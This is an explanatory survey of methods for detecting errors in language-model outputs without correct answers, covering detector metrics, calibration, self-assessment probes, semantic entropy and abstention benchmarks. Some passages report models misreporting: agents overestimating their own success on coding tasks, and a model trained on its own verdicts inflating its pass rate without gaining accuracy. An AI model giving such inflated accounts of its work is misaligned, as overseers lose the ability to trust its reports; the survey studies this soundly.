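# Detecting errors in language model outputs without ground truth

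## What an error detector is and how it is scored

On a test set, a script can find a language model's errors by comparing each output with a correct answer that someone has written down, called the *ground truth*. In ordinary use, such an answer is seldom available, and error detection without ground truth is the attempt to tell wrong outputs from right ones without it. A *detector* is anything that takes an output, with or without further evidence, and flags it as wrong or passes it. It may be a formula, a fixed rule, a test or another model.

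In one example from RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which human annotators marked the errors, someone wanted to know how much it typically costs to build a second storey onto a home. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the cost. The reply is fluent and cautious but wrong, because one passage gives a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot, and possibly as much as 500. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, showed the reply on its own to a *judge*, a language model asked to assess an output, and the judge found nothing wrong in three separate runs. The same judge flagged the reply when it was shown with the passages.

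The passages revealed this error without anyone having the correct answer. In other cases, the evidence might be the model's uncertainty or a program that crashes when someone runs it.

### Why nobody holds the correct answer

Ground truth is missing mostly because it costs too much to obtain. *Metric Match* (2026) puts an oncologist's labelling at up to 500 dollars an hour, for tasks that can take several hours each. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues collected about 3,000 judgements from practising lawyers on model-written work for 30 legal tasks, and valued the lawyers' time at about 48,500 dollars, or roughly 1,600 dollars a task. The number of outputs to label makes the problem worse. Each of the collections that Kumar and colleagues used took substantial expert effort to cover a few thousand outputs, and a deployed system can produce that many in seconds.

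Paying for expert judgment does not always settle whether an output is good, either. A strong legal brief can lose because the facts are bad, so the court's decision is a poor guide to the quality of the writing. Yang and colleagues note that each way of grading such work already amounts to a definition of quality. Medicine has a similar problem. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians had graded a model's reply against a written criterion, and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. They tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagree about borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement but accounted for only about 3% of the variation, so clearer questions would not increase agreement much.

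What counts as an error can be unsettled, even for a bibliography entry. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found that publishing venues have not agreed on whether a reference is fabricated if the paper exists but the conference is wrong, and that the answer changes which citation checker ranks best.

### Four kinds of evidence

At minimum, a detector has only what the model itself supplies: the probabilities it gave to its words, its stated confidence, the agreement among several attempts at the same question, or its review of its own finished work. These are all forms of *self-judgement*, and their weakness is the confident error. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) points out that a model that is wrong but certain shows low uncertainty by construction, so a detector that uses only that uncertainty has no sign of the error.

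A second model can check an answer by reading it alongside the question. It draws on its own knowledge, and its mistakes may differ from those of the model that wrote the answer. Such a *blind judge* is given no source document, no record of how the answer was produced, and no *reference answer* (an answer known or assumed to be correct, supplied for comparison). A judge given a reference answer can check the model's answer against it.

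An *informed judge* also sees the material that the answer had to be consistent with. This may be a set of retrieved passages, as in the second-floor case, or the *trace*, which is the record of the steps behind an output, including written reasoning, calls to outside tools and what the tools returned. Fixed rules can also be applied to a trace.

Finally, if the output is code or a calculation, someone can run it and check the result, which does not depend on how convincing the answer looks. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) requires an objective check to be independent, meaning that its errors are not correlated with those of the system it checks. Execution meets this requirement, unlike a second language model's opinion. However, execution can fail to reveal that an answer is incomplete. For example, substituting a proposed root into an equation confirms that the root is correct, but does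 not show whether the model missed another root.

*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) instead sorts the methods by mechanism into stated confidence and self-critique, signals from inside the model, external judges and reward models, and repeated sampling. This groups judges that see evidence with judges that don't, even though their performance differs greatly. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold, on claims that people had checked against source documents. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The cheapest judge with the source beat the most expensive one without it, which is a good reason to sort by evidence.

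None of these detectors needs the correct answer to the question being checked, but many needed correct answers earlier. DiVERSE, a checker of reasoning steps that Yin discusses, was trained on labels made by matching solutions against known answers. RouteLLM, which selects questions to send to a stronger model, was trained on human preference labels. Even an untrained detector usually has a threshold, and Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) note in *Balanced Accuracy* that setting it well takes labelled data, separate from the data used to score the result. The scores also come from labelled sets, so they carry over to live use only as far as the live outputs resemble the labelled ones.

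### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The *detection rate*, *d*, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, here 80%. The 10 wrong answers it missed are *false acceptances*. The 95 correct answers it flagged are *false alarms*, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct answers that it flags, here 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 40 out of 135, or about 30%, so a person who checks every flagged answer will find that about 70% of them are correct.

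Papers use "false positive" in two different senses. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) and *SLMJury* (2026) use it for a wrong answer that the judge accepts, because their positive verdict is "correct". Kim and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues use it for a flag on sound text. The detector in the example has a false-positive rate of 20% in the first sense and 10% in the second, so a reader who confuses the two will mistake one kind of error for the other. Calling the first a "false acceptance" and the second a "false alarm" avoids the confusion.

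A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Some small open-weight models that Kim and colleagues tried flagged more than 95% of all the references they saw, so they caught nearly every fabricated one, but their flags were useless for telling fabricated references from real ones. Experimenters therefore also run a detector on correct material, such as a clean run paired with each faulty one. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate gives *discrimination*, *d* − *f*, known earlier as Youden's J. It is 0.70 in the example and zero for a detector that flags everything, flags nothing or flags at random. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the detection rate and the share of correct answers left unflagged, (*d* + 1 − *f*)/2. It carries the same information on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and it is 0.85 in the example.

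Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a bad guide when errors are rare. The example detector gets 895 of 1,000 verdicts right, while a detector that never flags anything would get 950 right. Collot and colleagues report a case from a test set in which 8.3% of the responses broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and another caught 57%. The second judge had higher accuracy (0.90 versus 0.85) but lower balanced accuracy (0.75 versus 0.81).

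Balanced accuracy can also be the same for detectors that make different kinds of mistakes. A detector with *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.4 scores 0.75, and so does one with *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1, although the first catches more errors and wrongly flags more correct outputs. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports similar scores with opposite error profiles in practice, and recommends reporting both rates for each type of error.

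*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* the agreement expected from how often each rater uses each label, kappa is (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*). It suits cases where neither rater holds the truth: in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians agreed on whether answers were correct at an average kappa of 0.612. It suits the scoring of detectors less well, because it moves with the share of wrong answers. The same detector, with *d* and *f* unchanged, looks like this on two sets of answers:

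| Measure | 5% of answers wrong | 50% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 30% | 89% |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Discrimination | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |

### When errors are rare

Precision suffers most from rare errors. Write *e* for the share of answers that are wrong. Then

precision = *d e* / (*d e* + *f*(1 − *e*)).

This relationship is easier to see in odds. The odds that a flag is right equal (*d*/*f*) × *e*/(1 − *e*), where *d*/*f* depends on the detector and *e*/(1 − *e*) depends on how common errors are. In the example, *d*/*f* is 8 and the odds of an error are 1 to 19, so the odds that a flag is right are 8 to 19, or about 30%, as before.

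Kim and colleagues calculated how the precision of programs that look for fabricated references, meaning the share of their flags that are right, depends on how many references are bad. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the bad entries in their benchmark and raised false alarms on 15.4% of the good ones. Its precision would be 71.6% if 30% of references were bad, 23.6% if 5% were, and 10.7% if 2% were, which they consider realistic for a conference. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 47.6% of the bad entries, but its precision at 2% was higher, at 16.3%, because its false-alarm rate was only 5.0%. Looking up each entry's digital identifier gave the lowest false-alarm rate, 4.3%, but its precision at 2% was only 9.4% because it caught just 21.8% of the bad entries.

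The best measure depends on how the detector is used. Collot and colleagues argue for balanced accuracy, but they want to compare the error rates of whole models, where nobody reads the individual flags. When a team does read them, the false-alarm rate determines its workload, and Kim and colleagues treat that rate as the main limit on deployment. If a missed error would do serious harm, a detector with 10% precision may still be well worth using.

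### Scores instead of verdicts

Many detectors return a number, such as a probability of error, and flag an output when that number exceeds a chosen threshold. Each threshold gives a value of *d* and a value of *f*. Plotting *d* against *f* for all thresholds traces a curve, and the area under it, the *AUROC*, summarizes the detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random wrong output as more suspect than a random correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the ordering is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means every wrong output ranks above every correct one.

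*Calibration*, a separate property, is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its size. A model that states 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% of them right has zero calibration error, but its confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5.

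*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) measured both calibration error and AUROC for the language model that Apple ships on its devices. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% with a calibration error of 70 points, so it was right on roughly 29% of them. The AUROC of that confidence was 0.47. Subtracting 70 points from every stated confidence would remove most of the calibration error but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the answers would stay in the same order. Among the confident answers, a classifier that used 15 features visible to the user, including length, hedging and readability, separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.55.

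### What a pass rate hides

Teams often report the share of outputs that a judge passed as though it were the share that is correct. The two are linked by a short calculation. Let *a* be the true accuracy. Correct answers make up a share *a* of the total and pass at the rate 1 − *f*. Wrong answers make up 1 − *a* and pass at the rate 1 − *d*. The share passed is therefore

*p* = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) = (1 − *d*) + *a*(*d* − *f*).

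In the example, *p* = 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.865, which matches the 865 answers in the table. This pass rate of 86.5% understates the model's accuracy, which is 95%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the pass rate overstates accuracy when accuracy is below a crossover point and understates it when accuracy is above that point. In the notation used here, the crossover point is (1 − *d*)/(1 − *d* + *f*), or about 67% for the example detector.

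The factor *d* − *f* also shrinks differences between models. If one model is truly 10 points more accurate than another, the example detector will show a gap of 7 points. A detector with no discrimination (*d* = *f*) shows no gap, because every model gets the same pass rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports a case of this in a deployed assistant that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate reacted only to crashes and failed hard checks, so the perfect pass rate gave no information about the quality of the service.

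A detection rate can also change without a team noticing. Zhou trained a small model on school mathematics, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. Before training, the model was right 20.9% of the time and, as judge, accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers, with a discrimination of 0.313. The identity gives a pass rate of 0.651 + 0.209 × 0.313 = 0.716, which matches Zhou's measurement. After training, the pass rate was 0.94 but accuracy was still about 0.20, so the judge was accepting a larger share of the wrong answers. Anyone who knows *d* and *f* can solve the identity for *a* using *p*, but both rates have to match the answers now coming in, and in Zhou's experiment the rates measured before training no longer held.

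## Confidence in a single answer: probabilities, stated certainty and repeated sampling

The easiest evidence to gather about an answer comes from the model that produced it: its probabilities, its stated confidence, its internal activations and the agreement among its replies. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities that a team can estimate from this evidence. *Confidence* is the probability that a specific answer is correct, which helps in deciding whether to accept it. To decide whether to answer at all, it helps to estimate *uncertainty*, the spread of belief over all possible answers.

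### The probability of the words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*_T | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_T−1),

where *x* is the question and *y*₁ to *y*_T are the tokens of the answer. Long answers score low on this measure whatever their quality. Five tokens at 0.9 each come to 0.59, and ten come to 0.35. The usual correction takes the *T*-th root, which gives 0.9 in both cases. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that this is the only confidence signal a model has by construction, since someone has to elicit or interpret all the others.

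The length correction can hide a low probability on the token that matters most. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to nine tokens of a ten-token sentence and 0.3 to the other, which is the year of an event. The corrected score is still 0.88.

A language model assigns probabilities to wordings rather than claims, so a fact that can be phrased in many ways can look doubtful. For example, the probability is split between "Washington" and "George Washington" even though they are the same answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that each answer was a single token. They tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration generally improved with size.

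This worked only when the right answer was among the options. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. The models could compare concrete options, but that did not show that they could judge a single answer on its own.

### P(True): asking the model about its answer

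Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer a question freely, then showed it the question again with its own reply as a "proposed answer" and two options, (A) True and (B) False. *P(True)* is the probability the model assigns to (A). The judgement is read from the probability of a single token, however long the original answer was.

The tests covered trivia, arithmetic, predicting the final word of a story passage, school mathematics and programming. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration and, to a lesser extent, AUROC. Answers to which the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size.

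Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models than when they were their own. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers, or that the model may be overconfident about them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a related finding that models trained to follow instructions were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user, so the layout of the prompt can shift the score.

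Kadavath and colleagues got better results by showing the model several of its own attempts before asking it to assess one of them. In their example, the question is who the third US president was. The model sees five attempts, two of which are Thomas Jefferson, and has to assess the answer James Monroe. This method helped on all the short-answer tasks but helped less on mathematics and code, where each attempt is a long solution.

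### P(IK): predicting whether the model knows

*P(IK)*, where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate of the probability that it will answer a question correctly, made without considering any particular answer. If the question is who the third US president was, the model gives one P(IK) for the question, while P(True) should be high for the answer Jefferson and low for Monroe. P(IK) can therefore help decide which questions to send to a search tool, but it cannot identify which of several answers are wrong.

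Kadavath and colleagues trained it with an extra output attached to the network. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share that were correct as the target. If 20 were correct, the training set held 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the largest model got a question right more than half the time.

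| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all tasks except school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over very well to arithmetic but weakly to the other three tasks. Calibration carried over even less well, and scores on LAMBADA were uniformly low. It is also unclear how much P(IK) reflects self-knowledge, because a model could do well by learning which questions are hard in general. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data and found that each was only somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so general difficulty probably accounts for much of the score.

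Models that reason at length before answering have renewed interest in the distinction. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models of 7 and 30 billion parameters to give one confidence estimate before reasoning and another after it. When the two were learned together, the estimate made before reasoning received a weak training signal, collapsed to a few values early on and never recovered, so the method trains in two stages.

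### Confidence stated in words

Most users see only a model's text, so a stated percentage is often the only measure of confidence they can get. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that anyone can ask for one on almost any task, and that for instruction-trained models it is sometimes better calibrated than the token probabilities. But the percentage can change with the wording of the request. It also depends both on whether the model has any internal sign of doubt and on how accurately the percentage reflects it.

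For Apple's on-device model, for example, stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) looked for the point in a solution where confidence ought to fall. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems step by step, and after each step they stated their confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the reference solutions, located the first mistake in each attempt. When tested on 100 faulty solutions that people had already annotated, it found the exact step in 85.

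The four models' average stated confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9% at the step with the first mistake. Llama-3.1-8B's confidence fell by at least ten percentage points at 8.7% of first mistakes, but also at 4.1% of comparable steps in solutions without mistakes. The other three models' confidence fell that much at fewer than 2% of first mistakes. Because later steps are more likely to be off track, Theron compared steps at the same position. Stated confidence then distinguished off-track steps from on-track ones with an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.561, where 0.5 is chance.

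The stated confidence figures affected what the models wrote next. When Theron replaced the model's own figure at the faulty step with 10%, the solution recovered 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than with 95%, depending on the model. Inserting doubt after a correct step lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. The models could respond to doubt but hardly ever expressed it at the right moment, so a system that acts on stated confidence needs another source of doubt.

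Theron used only small models and problems that a model solved between 15% and 85% of the time, so the result may not carry over to the strongest systems. There is little published evidence on those systems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included some.

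### Probes on internal activations

A model's internal activity may contain signs of an error that don't appear in its text. As the model writes, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict from these numbers whether the answer is wrong. Running a probe requires access to the network's internals, so for most commercial models only the developer can do it.

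Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, built probes for LLaMA-2-7B, an older open model. The model answered about 15,000 questions on short passages, including some whose answers were not in the passage. For each reply, they stored the activations of all 32 layers at up to 96 tokens. They then gave the passage, question and reply to a second model, Mistral-7B, and used its classification of whether the passage supported the reply as the training label. Probes that could relate different layers and tokens to each other worked better than ones that averaged all the activations, which suggests that the signal is spread through the network.

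Running a probe took under 7 milliseconds, compared with more than 4 seconds to generate the reply, so it adds almost no delay. The weak point is the labels, because the probe learned to predict Mistral's labels, including the wrong ones, and those labels meant "supported by this passage" rather than "true". A probe trained this way may not help much with questions asked without a passage.

Probes have one advantage over the model's probabilities. Because their labels come from outside the model, a probe could in principle learn to flag a wrong answer to which the model assigns high probability. This requires the model's activations to differ between confident mistakes and confident correct answers, and they may not differ when the model has learned something false.

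### What post-training does to confidence

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions, give replies people prefer and solve problems. This *post-training* changes the model's confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated. They corrected most of the miscalibration on three tests by dividing the scores from which the model computes its probabilities by a *temperature* of 2.5. For a choice between true and false, this turns a confidence of 99% into about 86%. The adjustment does not change the order of the answers, so it cannot improve AUROC.

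Much recent post-training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and rewards the model only if it is correct. This reward does not encourage uncertainty. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B through such training on mathematics. The model's average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The paper's measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model became more accurate.

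The effect depends on the kind of training and on when someone reads the confidence. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same problems. One imitated correct solutions from a stronger model, one learned by reinforcement from the correctness of its answers, and one learned from the stronger model's token-by-token guidance on its own attempts, a method called on-policy distillation. Their confidence score for a token is

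*c* = −(1/*k*) Σ log *p*(*v*),

where the sum runs over the *k* most probable candidates *v* for the next token. It is high when one candidate dominates. With *k* = 2, candidates at 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.31, while candidates at 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.80.

Li and colleagues first measured this score before the model began reasoning and used it to predict which problems the model would solve. The average AUROC was 0.594 for the original model, 0.526 after imitation, 0.644 after distillation and 0.320 after reinforcement learning. The last result is worse than guessing because the model tended to be more confident on the problems it later failed. Two of the four test sets have only 30 problems each, but on the 500-problem set the AUROC after reinforcement learning was even lower, at 0.255.

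Averaging the score over finished solutions changed the ranking. Discarding less confident solutions helped only one of the three trained versions, the one trained with reinforcement learning. Its confidence became informative after it had committed to an approach. The distilled model's confidence was useful early on, but later its wrong solutions could have higher confidence than its right ones. A threshold tuned on one model can therefore fail completely on another trained from the same base.

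Developers can also train for calibration directly, for example by penalizing the model by its *Brier score*, the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). The expected penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the actual chance of being right. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 100% gives an expected penalty of 0.70, while stating 30% gives 0.21. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a round of calibration training before reinforcement learning improved both calibration and discrimination for every method it compared on Qwen3-8B. However, Lee and Lee (2026) report in *RL-ARC* that recent methods of this kind remain overconfident on questions unlike their training data and lose some reasoning ability. Their method reduces both problems by using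 the model's confidence in its reasoning to correct its confidence in the answer.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. *Self-consistency*, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, samples several solutions and takes the most common final answer. They designed it to improve accuracy, but the share of samples that give that answer also works as a confidence score.

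Taking the majority answer across many solutions often works better than taking the answer from the most confident one. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the model trained by imitation averaged 59.8% with the majority answer and 47.2% with the answer from its single most confident solution. The version trained by reinforcement did best with a majority vote among only the most confident tenth of its solutions, which scored 62.8%, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all of them.

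Counting votes is easy when the answer is a number. For answers in ordinary language, something has to decide which replies count as the same, and *semantic entropy* does this by grouping replies that share a meaning, an approach that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense trace to Kuhn and colleagues (2023). Two replies belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can check. The score is then

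*H* = −Σ *P*(*m*) ln *P*(*m*),

where the sum runs over the meanings *m*, and *P*(*m*) is the probability of that meaning. If the token probabilities are available, *P*(*m*) can come from adding up the probabilities of the replies in the group. Otherwise, the share of samples in the group will do. *H* is zero when every sample has the same meaning and grows as the samples spread out.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times where Marie Curie was born:

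| Meaning | Replies | Share | −*P* ln *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | "Warsaw" (3), "Warsaw, Poland" (2), "the Polish capital" (1) | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Paris | "Paris" (2), "Paris, France" (1) | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Kraków | "Kraków" (1) | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 1.10 if the answers were split evenly among three meanings, and 2.30 if there were ten different meanings. Counting the six wordings as six different answers would give an entropy of 1.70 and make the model look much less certain about Curie's birthplace than it is.

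The entropy describes all the sampled answers together, so it would still be 0.90 if six samples had been Paris and three Warsaw. A detector that has to pass or flag a particular answer also needs that answer's share of the samples. The actual shares are 0.6 for Warsaw and 0.3 for Paris.

### Stable mistakes

The entropy formula does not take the correct answer into account. Hu and colleagues recall that GPT-4o would confidently state that "strawberry" contains two Rs. If all ten sampled answers are two, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten were three, the correct answer. Agreement measures how stable an answer is under resampling, so it can't reveal a misconception that the model always repeats. Taking more samples doesn't help, because they only give a better estimate of the model's own distribution.

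Ten samples can also all agree when the model is slightly uncertain. A model that gives the same wrong answer nine times in ten will give it in all ten samples about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Sampled answers can agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4o may reply "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number between 1 and 10, although no number is more correct than another. They also cite evidence that each stage of post-training, from fine-tuning to preference training, reduces the variety of a model's outputs. If the samples become more alike without becoming more accurate, an entropy threshold set on the earlier model will miss too many errors.

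Semantic entropy can also flag correct answers as likely errors when a question has many correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues mention one such question, which asks for a composite number up to 100. A model that picked numbers from 1 to 100 at random would be right about three times in four, but its answers would mostly differ, so semantic entropy would flag nearly all of them.

Checking whether repeated answers agree works best for catching errors that differ from one sample to the next, such as a guessed date. The same method works for code, by running several generated programs and comparing their outputs. Neither check catches a mistake that all the samples share.

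### Whether models hold back

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models do so when they cannot give the correct answer. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A grading model compares each reply with the known answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The test therefore needs ground truth, but the model under test has to decide without it whether to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the *hallucination rate* as

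incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The rate is thus the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

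The hallucination rate's denominator excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. With accuracy *a* and hallucination rate *h*, the net score is *a* − *h*(1 − *a*), so any two of the three figures give the third. The values marked with an asterisk below were calculated this way and are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

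| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of those answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2%* | 4%* | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5%* | 7%* | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65%* | 50% | 17%* | 21%* | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57%* | 12%* | 13%* | 67 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, even though it guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, because it has fewer such questions than the other models. For someone deciding whether to believe a reply, the share of given answers that are wrong matters more than the net score. By that measure, an answer from Gemini 4 Argon is about one-fifth as likely to be wrong as one from Claude Opus 5.5, although Argon answers fewer questions correctly.

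A model that declines to answer some questions can be treated as an error detector that flags answers by withholding them. The hallucination rate measures how many errors get through but not how many false alarms occur, because nobody learns whether a withheld answer would have been right. A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates only 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8%, among the lowest on the leaderboard.

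The rate also depends on settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort. The figures quoted for the Anthropic and OpenAI models are from tests at maximum effort, so part of the gap between companies may be due to how the firm ran the test.

Developers seem able to train a model to hold back answers separately from training its knowledge. In the first version of the test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. In September 2026, before revising the questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy had risen only modestly.

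Scoring rules help explain why models guess. If a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile, and Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that this incentive in other tests encourages models to attempt every question. Under the net score, a wrong answer cancels a right one, so a guess raises the expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. A model can follow that rule only if its confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones.

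## Models reviewing their own finished work

Many systems now use a language model as an *agent*, which carries out a whole task, such as repairing a program, by taking a series of actions, reading the results and deciding when to stop. The check that takes the least work is to ask the model whether it succeeded. The model's estimate of its chance of success is called P(IS), for "probability that I succeed", and extends P(IK) from single questions to whole tasks.

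### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and tests determined whether each attempt succeeded. A second agent, built on the same model but unable to see the test results, estimated the chance of success. Because both agents used the same model, differences between the estimates reflect what the estimating agent could see and was asked to do.

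Before the work began, the estimating agent could read the task and the existing code but could not run anything. After 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it saw the record of the work so far. Once the work was finished, it saw the *patch*, the set of changes to the code, and judged whether it was correct. In a variant of this final review, the agent was prompted to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

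| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overestimate before the work | 35 points | 77 points | 37 points |
| Overestimate after the work | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Overestimate after looking for bugs | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
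| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

After finishing the work, GPT put its chance of success at 73% on average, Gemini at 77% and Claude at 61%. Overconfidence was much more common than underconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%.

For all three models, the estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary reviews did. But the 95% intervals are wide (for GPT, 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it), and none of the differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer. Some judges commit to their own answer first to try to avoid this problem. An estimate made before the work can reflect only how hard the task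 looks, so if a review of the patch does no better, the reviewer has probably learned little about whether that particular patch works.

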